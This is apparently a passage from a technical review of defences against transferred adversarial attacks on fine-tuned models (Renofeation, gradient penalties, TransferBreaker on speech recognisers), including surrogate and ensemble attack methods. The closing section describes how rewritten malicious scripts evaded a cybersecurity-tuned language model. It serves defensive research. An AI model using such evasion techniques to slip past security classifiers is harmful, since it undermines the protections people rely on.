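A more radical way to remove the resemblance is to discard the base model's weights. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks on 352 models fine-tuned from 21 families of public base models, and reports that having the base weights helped an attacker as much as having all other information about the target.

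Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, first compared existing ways of adapting a public ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to five smaller collections of images. Two of these methods keep the new model close to its base while fine-tuning all layers. *L2-SP* penalises changes to the weights, and *DELTA* penalises changes to the features, or activations, on clean images:

$$L_{\text{L2-SP}} = L + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_b\rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{DELTA}} = L + \lambda\sum_{l}\lVert h_t^{(l)}(x)-h_b^{(l)}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

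Here θ_b stands for the base model's weights, and l runs over the chosen layers.

The attack uses only the base model. It is designed to drive one activation in the layer before the classifier to a very high value and the others to zero. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, which is how often the attack changed a correct prediction into a wrong one, both in percent.

| Training method | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
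|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New final layer only | 84.22 / 96.06 | 67.02 / 96.47 | 73.64 / 92.49 | 72.54 / 88.95 | 88.52 / 86.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.84 / 89.36 | 77.67 / 50.33 | 77.19 / 73.75 | 75.37 / 54.75 | 95.71 / 14.07 |
| L2-SP | 83.82 / 94.08 | 77.51 / 50.08 | 77.22 / 92.16 | 75.15 / 66.73 | 95.63 / 16.75 |
| DELTA | 84.39 / 95.65 | 78.75 / 58.83 | 77.69 / 93.51 | 78.36 / 79.71 | 95.90 / 43.65 |
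| Training from scratch | 70.77 / 5.99 | 69.76 / 6.14 | 51.90 / 5.82 | 59.93 / 6.73 | 87.38 / 3.00 |

On every dataset, DELTA has the highest clean accuracy but is more vulnerable than ordinary fine-tuning. Training from scratch makes the attack fail almost completely, but clean accuracy is 8 to 25 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Training from random weights would lose even more accuracy with very little data. When Wang and colleagues had only ten photographs of each person, fine-tuning a public face model gave 93.47% accuracy, while the same network trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

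### Noisy feature distillation and weight averaging

Renofeation tries to keep the robustness of training from scratch while recovering the lost accuracy. It combines three changes:

1. *Random re-initialisation* replaces the base model's weights with random ones.
2. *Noisy feature distillation* trains the new model to imitate the base model's features on clean images, as DELTA does, while dropout randomly switches off 10% of the features. This makes it harder to copy the base model's features exactly.
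3. *Stochastic weight averaging* saves the weights every 500 steps in a final phase of training and uses their average.

The table shows what each part contributes, averaged over the five datasets. Feature mismatch is the remaining difference between the two models' features.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Feature mismatch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DELTA, from the base model's weights | 83.0 | 74.3 | – |
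| DELTA, from random weights | 81.7 | 31.8 | 0.83 |
| With dropout | 81.9 | 14.2 | 1.01 |
| With weight averaging | 82.0 | 12.0 | 0.98 |
| With both (Renofeation) | 81.7 | 6.9 | 1.11 |

Renofeation's average accuracy is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning's 81.6%. Evidently, the base model's features can restore most of the accuracy lost by training from scratch, without its original weights.

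Renofeation has lower clean accuracy than DELTA on dogs (78.11% compared with 84.39%), which isn't visible in the averages. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, which the base model was trained on. Chin and colleagues suggest that imitation on a small part of ImageNet can't recover everything the base model learned from all of it.

The results are similar with larger networks. On a ResNet-50, attack success averaged 4.4% with Renofeation and 65.7% with DELTA, while Renofeation's clean accuracy was about a percentage point lower. With only a third of the training images, Renofeation's average clean accuracy on ResNet-18 was 72.7%, compared with 75.4% for DELTA and 39.2% for training from scratch. Renofeation also takes longer to train, because models starting from random weights had 90,000 training steps instead of 30,000.

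Chin and colleagues also added adversarial training to DELTA. Attacks on that model succeeded 33.4% of the time, even with dropout and weight averaging, but the adversarial training used only three PGD steps and made no special use of the base model. A comparison with Base-AFT would be more informative. Chin and colleagues report no white-box attacks, and Renofeation probably offers little protection against such attacks because it doesn't train on adversarial examples.

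The stated perturbation budget lets each pixel change by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 102 of the 255 brightness levels and about 13 times the common budget of 8. This is enough to reduce a photograph to a narrow band of greys, yet networks trained from scratch still withstood about 94% of attacks. Either the attack used much less than this budget or the limit applied to pixel values on another scale. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those from studies at ε = 8.

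A less drastic option is to discard only some of the base model's weights. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) removes weights that are irrelevant to the new task before fine-tuning. In one ResNet-18 comparison, the resulting model lost a little accuracy but inherited 12% of the base model's defects, compared with 44% after standard fine-tuning.

### Clean and perturbed inputs need different treatment

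DELTA and TransferBreaker's Latent Jacobian Regularization both pull the new model towards the frozen base model's clean representation, but the two methods differ in which input they give the new model. DELTA makes transferred attacks more successful, while TransferBreaker's penalty makes them less successful.

DELTA compares clean with clean. When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so

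$$\lVert h_t(x)-h_b(x)\rVert_2^2 = 0, \qquad J_t(x) = J_b(x)$$

where J_t and J_b are the two models' Jacobians. The penalty is already zero, although the new model has inherited all of the base model's sensitivity. Training has no reason to reduce that sensitivity, and the penalty discourages changes that might have reduced it by accident.

TransferBreaker's penalty compares perturbed with clean. At the start of fine-tuning, it is approximately

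$$\lVert h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\rVert_2^2 \approx \lVert J_b(x)\,\delta\rVert_2^2$$

This is large because δ disturbs the base model. To lower the penalty without moving the clean representation, training has to make J_t(x)δ small, which makes the model less sensitive to changes along δ.

For example, suppose one activation in the base model is 2 for a clean recording and 7 for the perturbed version. If the new model has the same two values, its clean-to-clean penalty is (2 − 2)² = 0 and its perturbed-to-clean penalty is (7 − 2)² = 25. The second penalty is zero only when the new model's activation for the perturbed recording is 2.

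A fine-tuned model can resemble its base on clean inputs and still resist adversarial examples crafted on the base. FARE stays close to the original CLIP on clean images, but perturbations crafted on that CLIP have almost no effect on FARE.

Inherited weights explain only part of DELTA's vulnerability. When DELTA starts from random weights, it inherits none of the base model's Jacobian, but attacks still succeed 31.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for training from scratch without imitation. Matching the base model's features on many images probably also teaches the new model how those features change from one image to another, and so passes on some of the base model's sensitivity. This would explain why dropout and weight averaging help, since both make the match less exact.

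### Making the gradients differ

Activations are also a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) studied companies that keep a large model on a server and publish a smaller version for phones. They fine-tuned the public model to differ from the private one. An organisation using someone else's base model can't change the public model, but the results are still relevant because the angle between the two models' gradients affects transfer in the same way whichever model changes.

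They tried penalising three kinds of similarity on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results when each penalty has a weight of 1. *Relative fooling* is the accuracy lost to transferred attacks divided by the accuracy lost to white-box attacks. The last column shows the results for an attacker who can also query the private model.

| Penalty on similarity of | Public model's clean accuracy (%) | Relative fooling, PGD | Query attack success (%) |
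|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 91–92 | 1.00 | 99–100 |
| Activations | 91 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Outputs | 90 | 0.67 | 86 |
| Input gradients | 91 | 0.09 | 15 |

Training the new model's activations to differ from the base model's had no effect on PGD, but training its gradients to differ almost stopped the attack. The attacks were untargeted, so the activation result is consistent with the weak protection that neuron distances gave against untargeted attacks on faces and irises.

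The gradient penalty is much less effective on ImageNet. When Hong and colleagues combined it with 8-bit compression of the public model, relative fooling under PGD was still 0.91. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 lowered clean accuracy to 72%, and relative fooling rose again, to 0.86.

The penalty is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, not when they are perpendicular. If training made the gradients opposite, an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the perturbation. Penalising the square of the cosine would avoid this.

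An organisation could also use two private models with different weaknesses. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) proposes training such a pair and flagging any image on which their outputs differ too much.

### Are there really no countermeasures?

Wang and colleagues wrote that neuron-distance training has "no clear countermeasures", because attackers can't reproduce the retrained model without the private training data. They also found that after this training, their fingerprinting method, which queries the private model with specially made images, could no longer identify the base model the organisation had used.

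Later studies make this confidence hard to justify, because attackers may not need the same data or an exact copy of the model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a public file-type classifier that Google uses in Gmail. Changing ten bytes of a file fooled the classifier about 90% of the time with white-box access. The rate was 35% against a version trained from a different random starting point. The researchers came close to the white-box rate by training more surrogates on similar data and attacking them all at once.

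The same concern applies to Renofeation. Starting from random weights removes what the model would inherit from its base, but two models trained separately for the same task can still share weaknesses. An attacker with suitable data could also train their own model with Renofeation and craft adversarial examples on it. Chin and colleagues tested only attacks crafted on the base model.

Nasr and colleagues then tested Hong and colleagues' gradient penalty on Magika. The penalty made transferred attacks less effective at first, but attackers who trained several surrogates with the same penalty needed to change far fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate.

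Differentiators also become much weaker when attackers know about them. Wu and colleagues report that untargeted attacks on faces succeeded 8.5% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the defence, 40.0% when they knew everything except how much of each layer it deletes, and 80.1% when they could reproduce the pruned models exactly. The TransferBreaker paper likewise found that surrogates trained with the TransferBreaker recipe produce stronger attacks than the base model does.

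None of these studies tested neuron-distance training against attacks crafted on a surrogate. The private change r might differ enough between training runs that a targeted attack crafted on one surrogate would fail. An attacker could then train several surrogates and look for a perturbation that works on all of them. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) similarly notes that reducing transfer between pairs of models is not enough against an attacker who holds several versions.

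### Evidence from transformers

The main tests of neuron distances, differentiators and Renofeation used convolutional networks, and there seem to be no published tests of these methods on transformers. The closest evidence comes from speech, where Nafez and colleagues compared different anchors on Whisper and wav2vec2. Their results support anchoring perturbed inputs to clean representations, but their comparison didn't include a clean-to-clean penalty or random re-initialisation.

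Zheng and colleagues compared full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Their results suggest that a fine-tuned model's resemblance to its base matters in vision transformers too, but don't show that a defence could safely remove that resemblance.

Random re-initialisation would probably be hardest to use on the models that organisations now most want to fine-tune, such as Whisper and CLIP. Renofeation recovered most of its accuracy by imitating an ImageNet network on 2,000 to 12,000 training images. Whisper and CLIP learned from far more data, and an organisation with thirty hours of speech would have to teach a randomly initialised network almost everything from those recordings.

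A compromise is to train only part of the system from scratch, as ZePAD does with one of its three encoders. For the other two, Lei and colleagues chose public encoders pretrained with different methods, hoping they would share few weaknesses. The organisation then doesn't have to rely on the new encoder alone.

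## Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how an organisation hardened its model can apply the same defence to the same public base model with different data, then craft perturbations on the resulting surrogate. When Nafez and colleagues ran this attack on Polish and Portuguese speech recognisers, Base-AFT lost its advantage. The average word error rate under attack was 56.7 for Base-AFT, 45.0 for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 43.1 for the full TransferBreaker defence.

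The full defence does better than Base-AFT here because its third component, HybridGrad, also uses the gradients of the model being trained. This makes the defence slightly less accurate on clean speech and somewhat less effective against perturbations from the base model.

### Attacking through a surrogate

The private models were trained on Common Voice, which has many speakers and varied recording conditions. The surrogates were trained on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public audiobook collection with fewer speakers and cleaner sound. The attacker then runs the usual fifty-step attack on the surrogate at 27 dB and never queries the private model.

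Most attackers would have the resources to do this, because the TransferBreaker code is public and hardening Whisper-medium with 30 hours of speech takes about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card.

To first order, a transferred perturbation does the most damage when the source model's gradient agrees in sign with the private model's. Base-AFT limits this damage when the source is the base model, but doesn't directly limit it when the source is a surrogate. Two models that start from the same weights and go through the same training probably change in similar ways. The surrogate's gradient should therefore be a better guide to the private model's gradient than the base model's is.

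The results fit this account. When attackers craft examples on a surrogate instead of the base model, Base-AFT's average WER rises from 23.0 to 56.7, while that of standard adversarial fine-tuning rises only from 37.6 to 45.0. The standard method computes its training perturbations on the new model, so it already covers many of the directions that attackers can find with a surrogate.

### How far to trust the comparison with standard training

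The full defence beat standard adversarial fine-tuning by 1.9 points, which is too small a lead to rely on without error bars. Nafez and colleagues also give only the average for the standard method, so we can't tell whether the lead held in all six combinations of language and model.

It is also unclear which surrogate they used to test the standard baseline. They define the adaptive attacker as someone who repeats the TransferBreaker procedure, then write that they tested the baseline "under the same Surrogate-Adv setting". This could mean that the attacker used a TransferBreaker surrogate against every target, or that the attacker copied whichever defence the target used.

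If every attack used a TransferBreaker surrogate, that surrogate was trained differently from the standard models. This would probably make the attack on them weaker than one from an attacker who copied standard training, so the full defence's true lead could be larger. Base-AFT's weakness is a safer conclusion, because a mismatched surrogate would probably have helped it too, and it still did worst.

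### How HybridGrad computes a perturbation

HybridGrad looks for perturbations that fool both the frozen base model and the model in training. It uses ten PGD steps, each of which works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on both models at the current perturbed recording.
2. Divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that neither model dominates just because its gradients are larger.
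3. Combine the two, with a weight that shifts from the base model towards the new model as the steps go on.
4. Add the result to a running total, move every audio sample by a fixed amount in the direction of the total's sign, and clip the perturbation to the budget.

In symbols, step j (counting from 0) updates the running total m by

$$m_{j+1} = \mu\, m_j + (1-w_j)\,\frac{g_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert_1} + w_j\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1}, \qquad w_j = \gamma\,\frac{j+1}{n}$$

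where g_b and g_t are the gradients of the base model and the new one, μ = 0.9, n = 10 and γ = 0.5. The new model's weight therefore rises from 0.05 at the first step to 0.5 at the last.

In the earlier three-number example, the gradients are g_t = (3, −1, 2) and g_b = (1, 2, −1), and the budget is 0.1. Without momentum, an equal mix of the normalised gradients is about (0.38, 0.17, 0.04). All three entries are positive, so the perturbation raises every input number.

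| Gradient used | Perturbation | Change in base model's loss | Change in new model's loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base model only | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | +0.4 | 0 |
| Equal mix | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| New model only | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The mixed perturbation is not the worst one for either model, but it is the only one of the three that harms both.

In practice, HybridGrad stays closer to the base model than an equal mix would, because the running total still contains gradients from earlier steps. At the last step, the base model's gradients make up about two thirds of the total by weight.

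Each training step uses either a Base-AFT perturbation or a HybridGrad one, chosen at random with equal probability, and applies the latent penalty to it. Using both at every step nearly doubled the training time for Whisper-medium in Polish, from 20.8 to 40.5 hours. It lowered WER under base-model attack only from 24.2 to 23.8, and clean WER rose from 12.0 to 12.2. Nafez and colleagues did not report how the version that uses both performs against a surrogate.

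### Why mixing the gradients should help

The argument for HybridGrad rests on what Nafez and colleagues call *fundamental* perturbations, which fool the base model and still work after fine-tuning. If V_b and V_t are the sets of perturbations that fool the base and fine-tuned models, the fundamental ones lie in their overlap:

$$V_F(x) \subseteq V_b(x) \cap V_t(x)$$

They argue that training on this overlap gives the model the robustness it needs without the burden of resisting every possible perturbation.

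However, an attacker with a surrogate doesn't need to fool the base model, only to exploit weaknesses that the surrogate shares with the private model. The same training could have produced some new weaknesses in both models, and HybridGrad would tend to miss these because it is biased towards perturbations that also fool the base model.

The order of the weights also seems to matter less than the theory suggests. The researchers start with the base model because a surrogate moves from the base towards the target during its own training. They tested two alternatives on Whisper-medium in Polish.

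| Weighting of the two gradients | Clean WER | WER, attack from base | WER, attack from surrogate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal throughout | 12.7 | 27.2 | 49.0 |
| New model first, then base | 12.5 | 26.4 | 44.8 |
| Base first, then new model | 12.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 |

Reversing the order raises WER under the surrogate attack by only 0.7 points. Keeping the weights equal raises it by 4.9 points, which the explanation based on order doesn't predict. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

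Giving the new model's gradient more weight helps only up to a point. For the same recogniser, the WER under the surrogate attack fell from 48.5 with γ = 0.2 to 44.1 with γ = 0.5, then rose to 45.2 with γ = 1. Wav2vec2 followed the same pattern, with WERs of 45.1, 40.7 and 41.1.

### What each component contributes

Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper-medium, wav2vec2 and MMS-1B in Polish and Portuguese with Base-AFT alone, with each of the other two components added separately, and with all three together. The table gives averages over these six model-language pairs, then the results for Whisper-medium in Polish. The last two rows are for comparison, and in one of them standard perturbations replace HybridGrad's.

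| Training method | Clean, average | Base attack, average | Surrogate attack, average | Clean, Polish Whisper | Base attack, Polish Whisper | Surrogate attack, Polish Whisper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base-AFT | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 | 11.0 | 22.4 | 57.6 |
| Base-AFT and latent penalty | 15.2 | 21.2 | 56.0 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 56.6 |
| Base-AFT and HybridGrad | 15.9 | 26.6 | 44.5 | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.8 |
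| All three (full defence) | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 |
| Base-AFT and standard perturbations | 16.5 | 28.9 | 45.2 | 13.1 | 30.2 | 46.8 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 12.9 | 44.0 | – |

HybridGrad provides nearly all the protection against surrogates. Adding it to Base-AFT lowers WER under that attack by 12.2 points, while adding only the latent penalty lowers it by 0.7. But HybridGrad also raises WER under base-model attack by 3.6 points, and the latent penalty reverses 2.7 points of that increase.

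Mixing the gradients has only a small advantage over alternating between base-model and standard perturbations. If the alternating version had no latent penalty, as its name suggests, it should be compared with HybridGrad without the penalty, which leads by 0.6 points on clean speech, 2.3 under base-model attack and 0.8 under surrogate attack. For MMS-1B, HybridGrad is slightly worse than alternating under surrogate attack in both languages. Most of the protection against surrogates apparently comes from including the new model's gradients, regardless of how the defender combines them with the base model's.

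The choice of defence therefore depends on which attackers an organisation expects. Compared with Base-AFT plus the latent penalty, the full defence makes 2.8 more errors per 100 words under base-model attack and 12.9 fewer under surrogate attack. Their average error rates are equal when about 18% of attacks come from surrogates. Since anyone can train a surrogate in a day, the full defence looks like the better choice for an organisation facing determined attackers. An organisation mainly worried about opportunists using the public model would do better without HybridGrad, and its clean WER would also be 0.6 points lower.

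### From the base model to full access

Attacks on the full defence become steadily stronger as the attacker learns more. The figures are WERs.

| What the attacker has | Polish, Whisper-medium | Polish, wav2vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Portuguese, wav2vec2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Base model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Base model and defence | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
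| Base model, defence and private data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Full access to the private model | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

Knowing the defence gains the attacker 16 to 23 points, while access to the private training data adds only about 4.5. An organisation that follows a published recipe but keeps its recordings secret is therefore withholding the information that would help an attacker less.

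In the fourth row, the surrogate differs from the private model only in its random seed, yet the attack is still 8 to 9 points weaker than the white-box attack. Nafez and colleagues conclude that differences between training runs keep surrogate attacks below white-box strength. But they tried only one such surrogate per model. Nasr and colleagues came close to white-box success on Google's file-type classifier by attacking several surrogates at once, so an attacker who trains more surrogates may narrow the gap.

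Under white-box attacks, the full defence and standard adversarial fine-tuning have WERs within 0.6 points of each other in all four settings. Base-AFT's WER is 6 to 9 points higher than the full defence's. None of these models is usable under these attacks, since each makes more than 54 errors per 100 words, but they still do much better than PubDef, the image defence whose accuracy fell to zero.

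These white-box figures may also overstate the models' robustness, because the researchers used only their own fifty-step attack. They crafted examples with a thousand-step attack and a version of AutoAttack, but only on the base model. Running those attacks directly on the hardened models would show whether any of the robustness comes from gradient masking.

Compared with Base-AFT, the full defence lowers WER by about 13 points under surrogate attack and 8 under white-box attack in these four settings. This difference somewhat supports the claim that HybridGrad concentrates on weaknesses that related models share. If it protected equally in every direction, one might expect the two improvements to be closer.

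### Stronger and different attacks

Some attacks are designed to transfer well. Among those that Nafez and colleagues tried, the strongest in most settings makes small random changes to the recording before each gradient computation, for example by shifting, stretching or filtering it. This makes the perturbation depend less on the exact details of the source model. When the attacks were crafted on the base model, the full defence's WER was 1.4 to 3.2 points higher under this attack than under the usual one.

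They also tried an ensemble attack on the Polish models, which looks for perturbations that work on several surrogates at once. It took about twelve times as much gradient computation as the single-surrogate attack. WER rose by 1.9 to 2.3 points for the full defence and by 2.6 to 2.8 for Base-AFT.

This probably understates what an ensemble can do, because the six surrogates were similar checkpoints from a single training run. Surrogates from separate runs would better show the attacker which weaknesses a new run is likely to have. *TransferBench* (2025), a benchmark of ensemble attacks, finds that earlier evaluations neglected defended targets and the choice of surrogates. In its tests, success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker used, and ensembles did best when the surrogates resembled the target. Surrogates fine-tuned from the target's base model should resemble the target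 closely.

TransferBreaker's tests also leave out targeted attacks. Perfect robustness to untargeted attacks would prevent these too, since a model that always gives the right transcript can't give the attacker's. But Nafez and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't guarantee perfect robustness.

The omission of targeted attacks may matter more in speech. These attacks are usually harder to transfer, but *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023) reported that recognisers pretrained on unlabelled audio are unusually prone to such transfer. Wav2vec2 and MMS-1B were both pretrained this way, so a defender who fears forged voice commands should test for targeted attacks separately.

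### Training time

Nafez and colleagues measured training costs on about 30 hours of Polish speech with a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Training method | Whisper-medium, hours per epoch | Whisper-medium, peak memory (GB) | wav2vec2, hours per epoch | wav2vec2, peak memory (GB) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.42 | 17.2 | 0.14 | 18.1 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 2.91 | 18.9 | 1.00 | 18.4 |
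| Full TransferBreaker | 5.20 | 21.7 | 1.80 | 19.3 |

The full defence takes about twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8 times as long as the standard method. The organisation spends this time once per model, and the finished recogniser runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Extra computation doesn't explain the full defence's advantage against base-model attacks. Eight epochs of standard adversarial fine-tuning on Whisper-medium take about 23 hours, slightly longer than four epochs of the full defence. Under base-model attack, the model with eight epochs of standard training had a WER of 41.5, compared with 24.2 for the full defence. There is no equivalent result for surrogate attacks, where longer standard training could easily eliminate the full defence's 1.9-point lead.

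The researchers don't give a separate time for Base-AFT. It could be much faster, because an organisation could compute the fixed perturbations once and reuse them in every epoch, as PubDef does. HybridGrad doesn't save this time because its perturbations change with the new model's weights.

### When the source model is itself robust

A TransferBreaker surrogate is adversarially trained, which may partly explain why attacks crafted on it are strong. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) reports that adversarially trained image classifiers produce perturbations that transfer better than those from ordinary classifiers. The study covers 36 architectures, from which the transfer tests draw eight source models and sixteen targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack.

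| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy of ordinary targets (%) | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary models | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes classifiers rely on whole objects and their parts, which many models recognise, instead of textures that only some use. Perturbations that disrupt the shared features then work on many models.

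These results look more dramatic than they are because the models trained at ε = 2 but faced transferred attacks at ε = 16. A white-box attack at ε = 5 already cut the adversarially trained models' accuracy to between 3% and 13%, so they had little robustness left at ε = 16.

Fenaux and colleagues got the opposite result for ordinary targets, so robust models are not better sources in general. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, perturbations from ordinary models raised those targets' average error rate by 71.4 points, compared with 22.2 points from the best defended source. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4, the increases were 33.2 and 8.2 points.

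In both studies, however, robust sources work better than ordinary ones against robust targets, and this also holds at small perturbation budgets. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet-50 at ε = 4. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it on 0.4% of images, while those from robust models with other architectures fooled it on about 7%. Both rates are low, but a test using only the ordinary source would have missed most of this vulnerability.

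TransferBreaker's main test attacks a hardened model with adversarial examples crafted on an ordinary base model, the least effective pairing in these image studies. Some of the apparent protection could come from this mismatch. An attacker might also not need to know the defence's training recipe, if any adversarially trained version of Whisper is a good enough surrogate. Testing the full defence against examples crafted on two more surrogates, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with standard adversarial fine-tuning, would separate the value of knowing the recipe from the value of having a robust source model.

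Knowing only that a model has a defence seems to help an attacker little. Fenaux and colleagues modelled attacker and defender as players who each choose between ordinary and defended models. Revealing the defender's choice lowered the defender's accuracy by at most about one point, partly because an attacker who has to guess will already expect a defence most of the time. An organisation can therefore probably say that it hardened its model, as long as it doesn't publish enough for others to reproduce the training.

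These findings also complicate the choice of a base model, because a robust public model is a better starting point for adversarial fine-tuning but gives the attacker a robust source that closely matches the target. All four of TransferBreaker's base models are ordinary, so its results don't show whether Base-AFT would work as well if it started from a robust one.

Purifiers, which clean an input before the model sees it, have the same problem. Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others that use filtering, compression or diffusion. At ε = 4, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had the exact classifier behind the purifier, which makes the task easier than attacking a private fine-tuned model. But the result shows that keeping the choice of purifier secret adds little protection if similar public purifiers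 share its weaknesses.

### Failures that fine-tuning creates

Base-AFT assumes that the new model inherits its dangerous weaknesses from the base model, but fine-tuning can also create new ones. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) found such weaknesses in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for cybersecurity. The model's task was to decide whether scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language, were malicious.

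On ordinary scripts, the specialised model had 100% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing their behaviour. The specialised model missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, all of which it had recognised in their original form, while Llama missed none.

The misses fell into a few narrow groups, so they don't show how often such failures would occur in practice. Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, but the specialised model seems to derive from the plain pretrained version of Llama, so some of the difference between the two could come from the general instruction training each received.

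Measurements inside the specialised model suggest how the failures arise. The parts that detect malicious content, which came from Llama, still responded to the rewritten scripts, but later computations reversed their effect on the answer. Fetterman attributes this to associations learned in fine-tuning that made the model too dependent on the usual form of certain commands. Changing the prompt's instructions fixed some misses and introduced others.

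Base-AFT can't target failures like these, because it searches for inputs on which the base model does badly, and here the base model does well. HybridGrad might find a few, since it uses the new model's gradients, but it is biased towards perturbations that also harm the base model. Standard adversarial fine-tuning doesn't have this bias, which is a reason to keep using some standard perturbations even if they do slightly worse on average.

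The parallel with speech is loose, because rewriting a script is very different from adding faint noise to a recording. Nafez and colleagues could check for new weaknesses by running the perturbations from their white-box tests on the base model. Any that fool the private model but don't change the base model's transcript would suggest that fine-tuning had created a weakness.

Fetterman proposes a similar comparison for security models before deployment. The comparison measures how the base and fine-tuned models react when the most telling words in known malicious scripts are masked, and flags any group of scripts where the two react in opposite ways. Here it flagged one of the groups with consistent misses before the fine-tuned model had been given any rewritten scripts.
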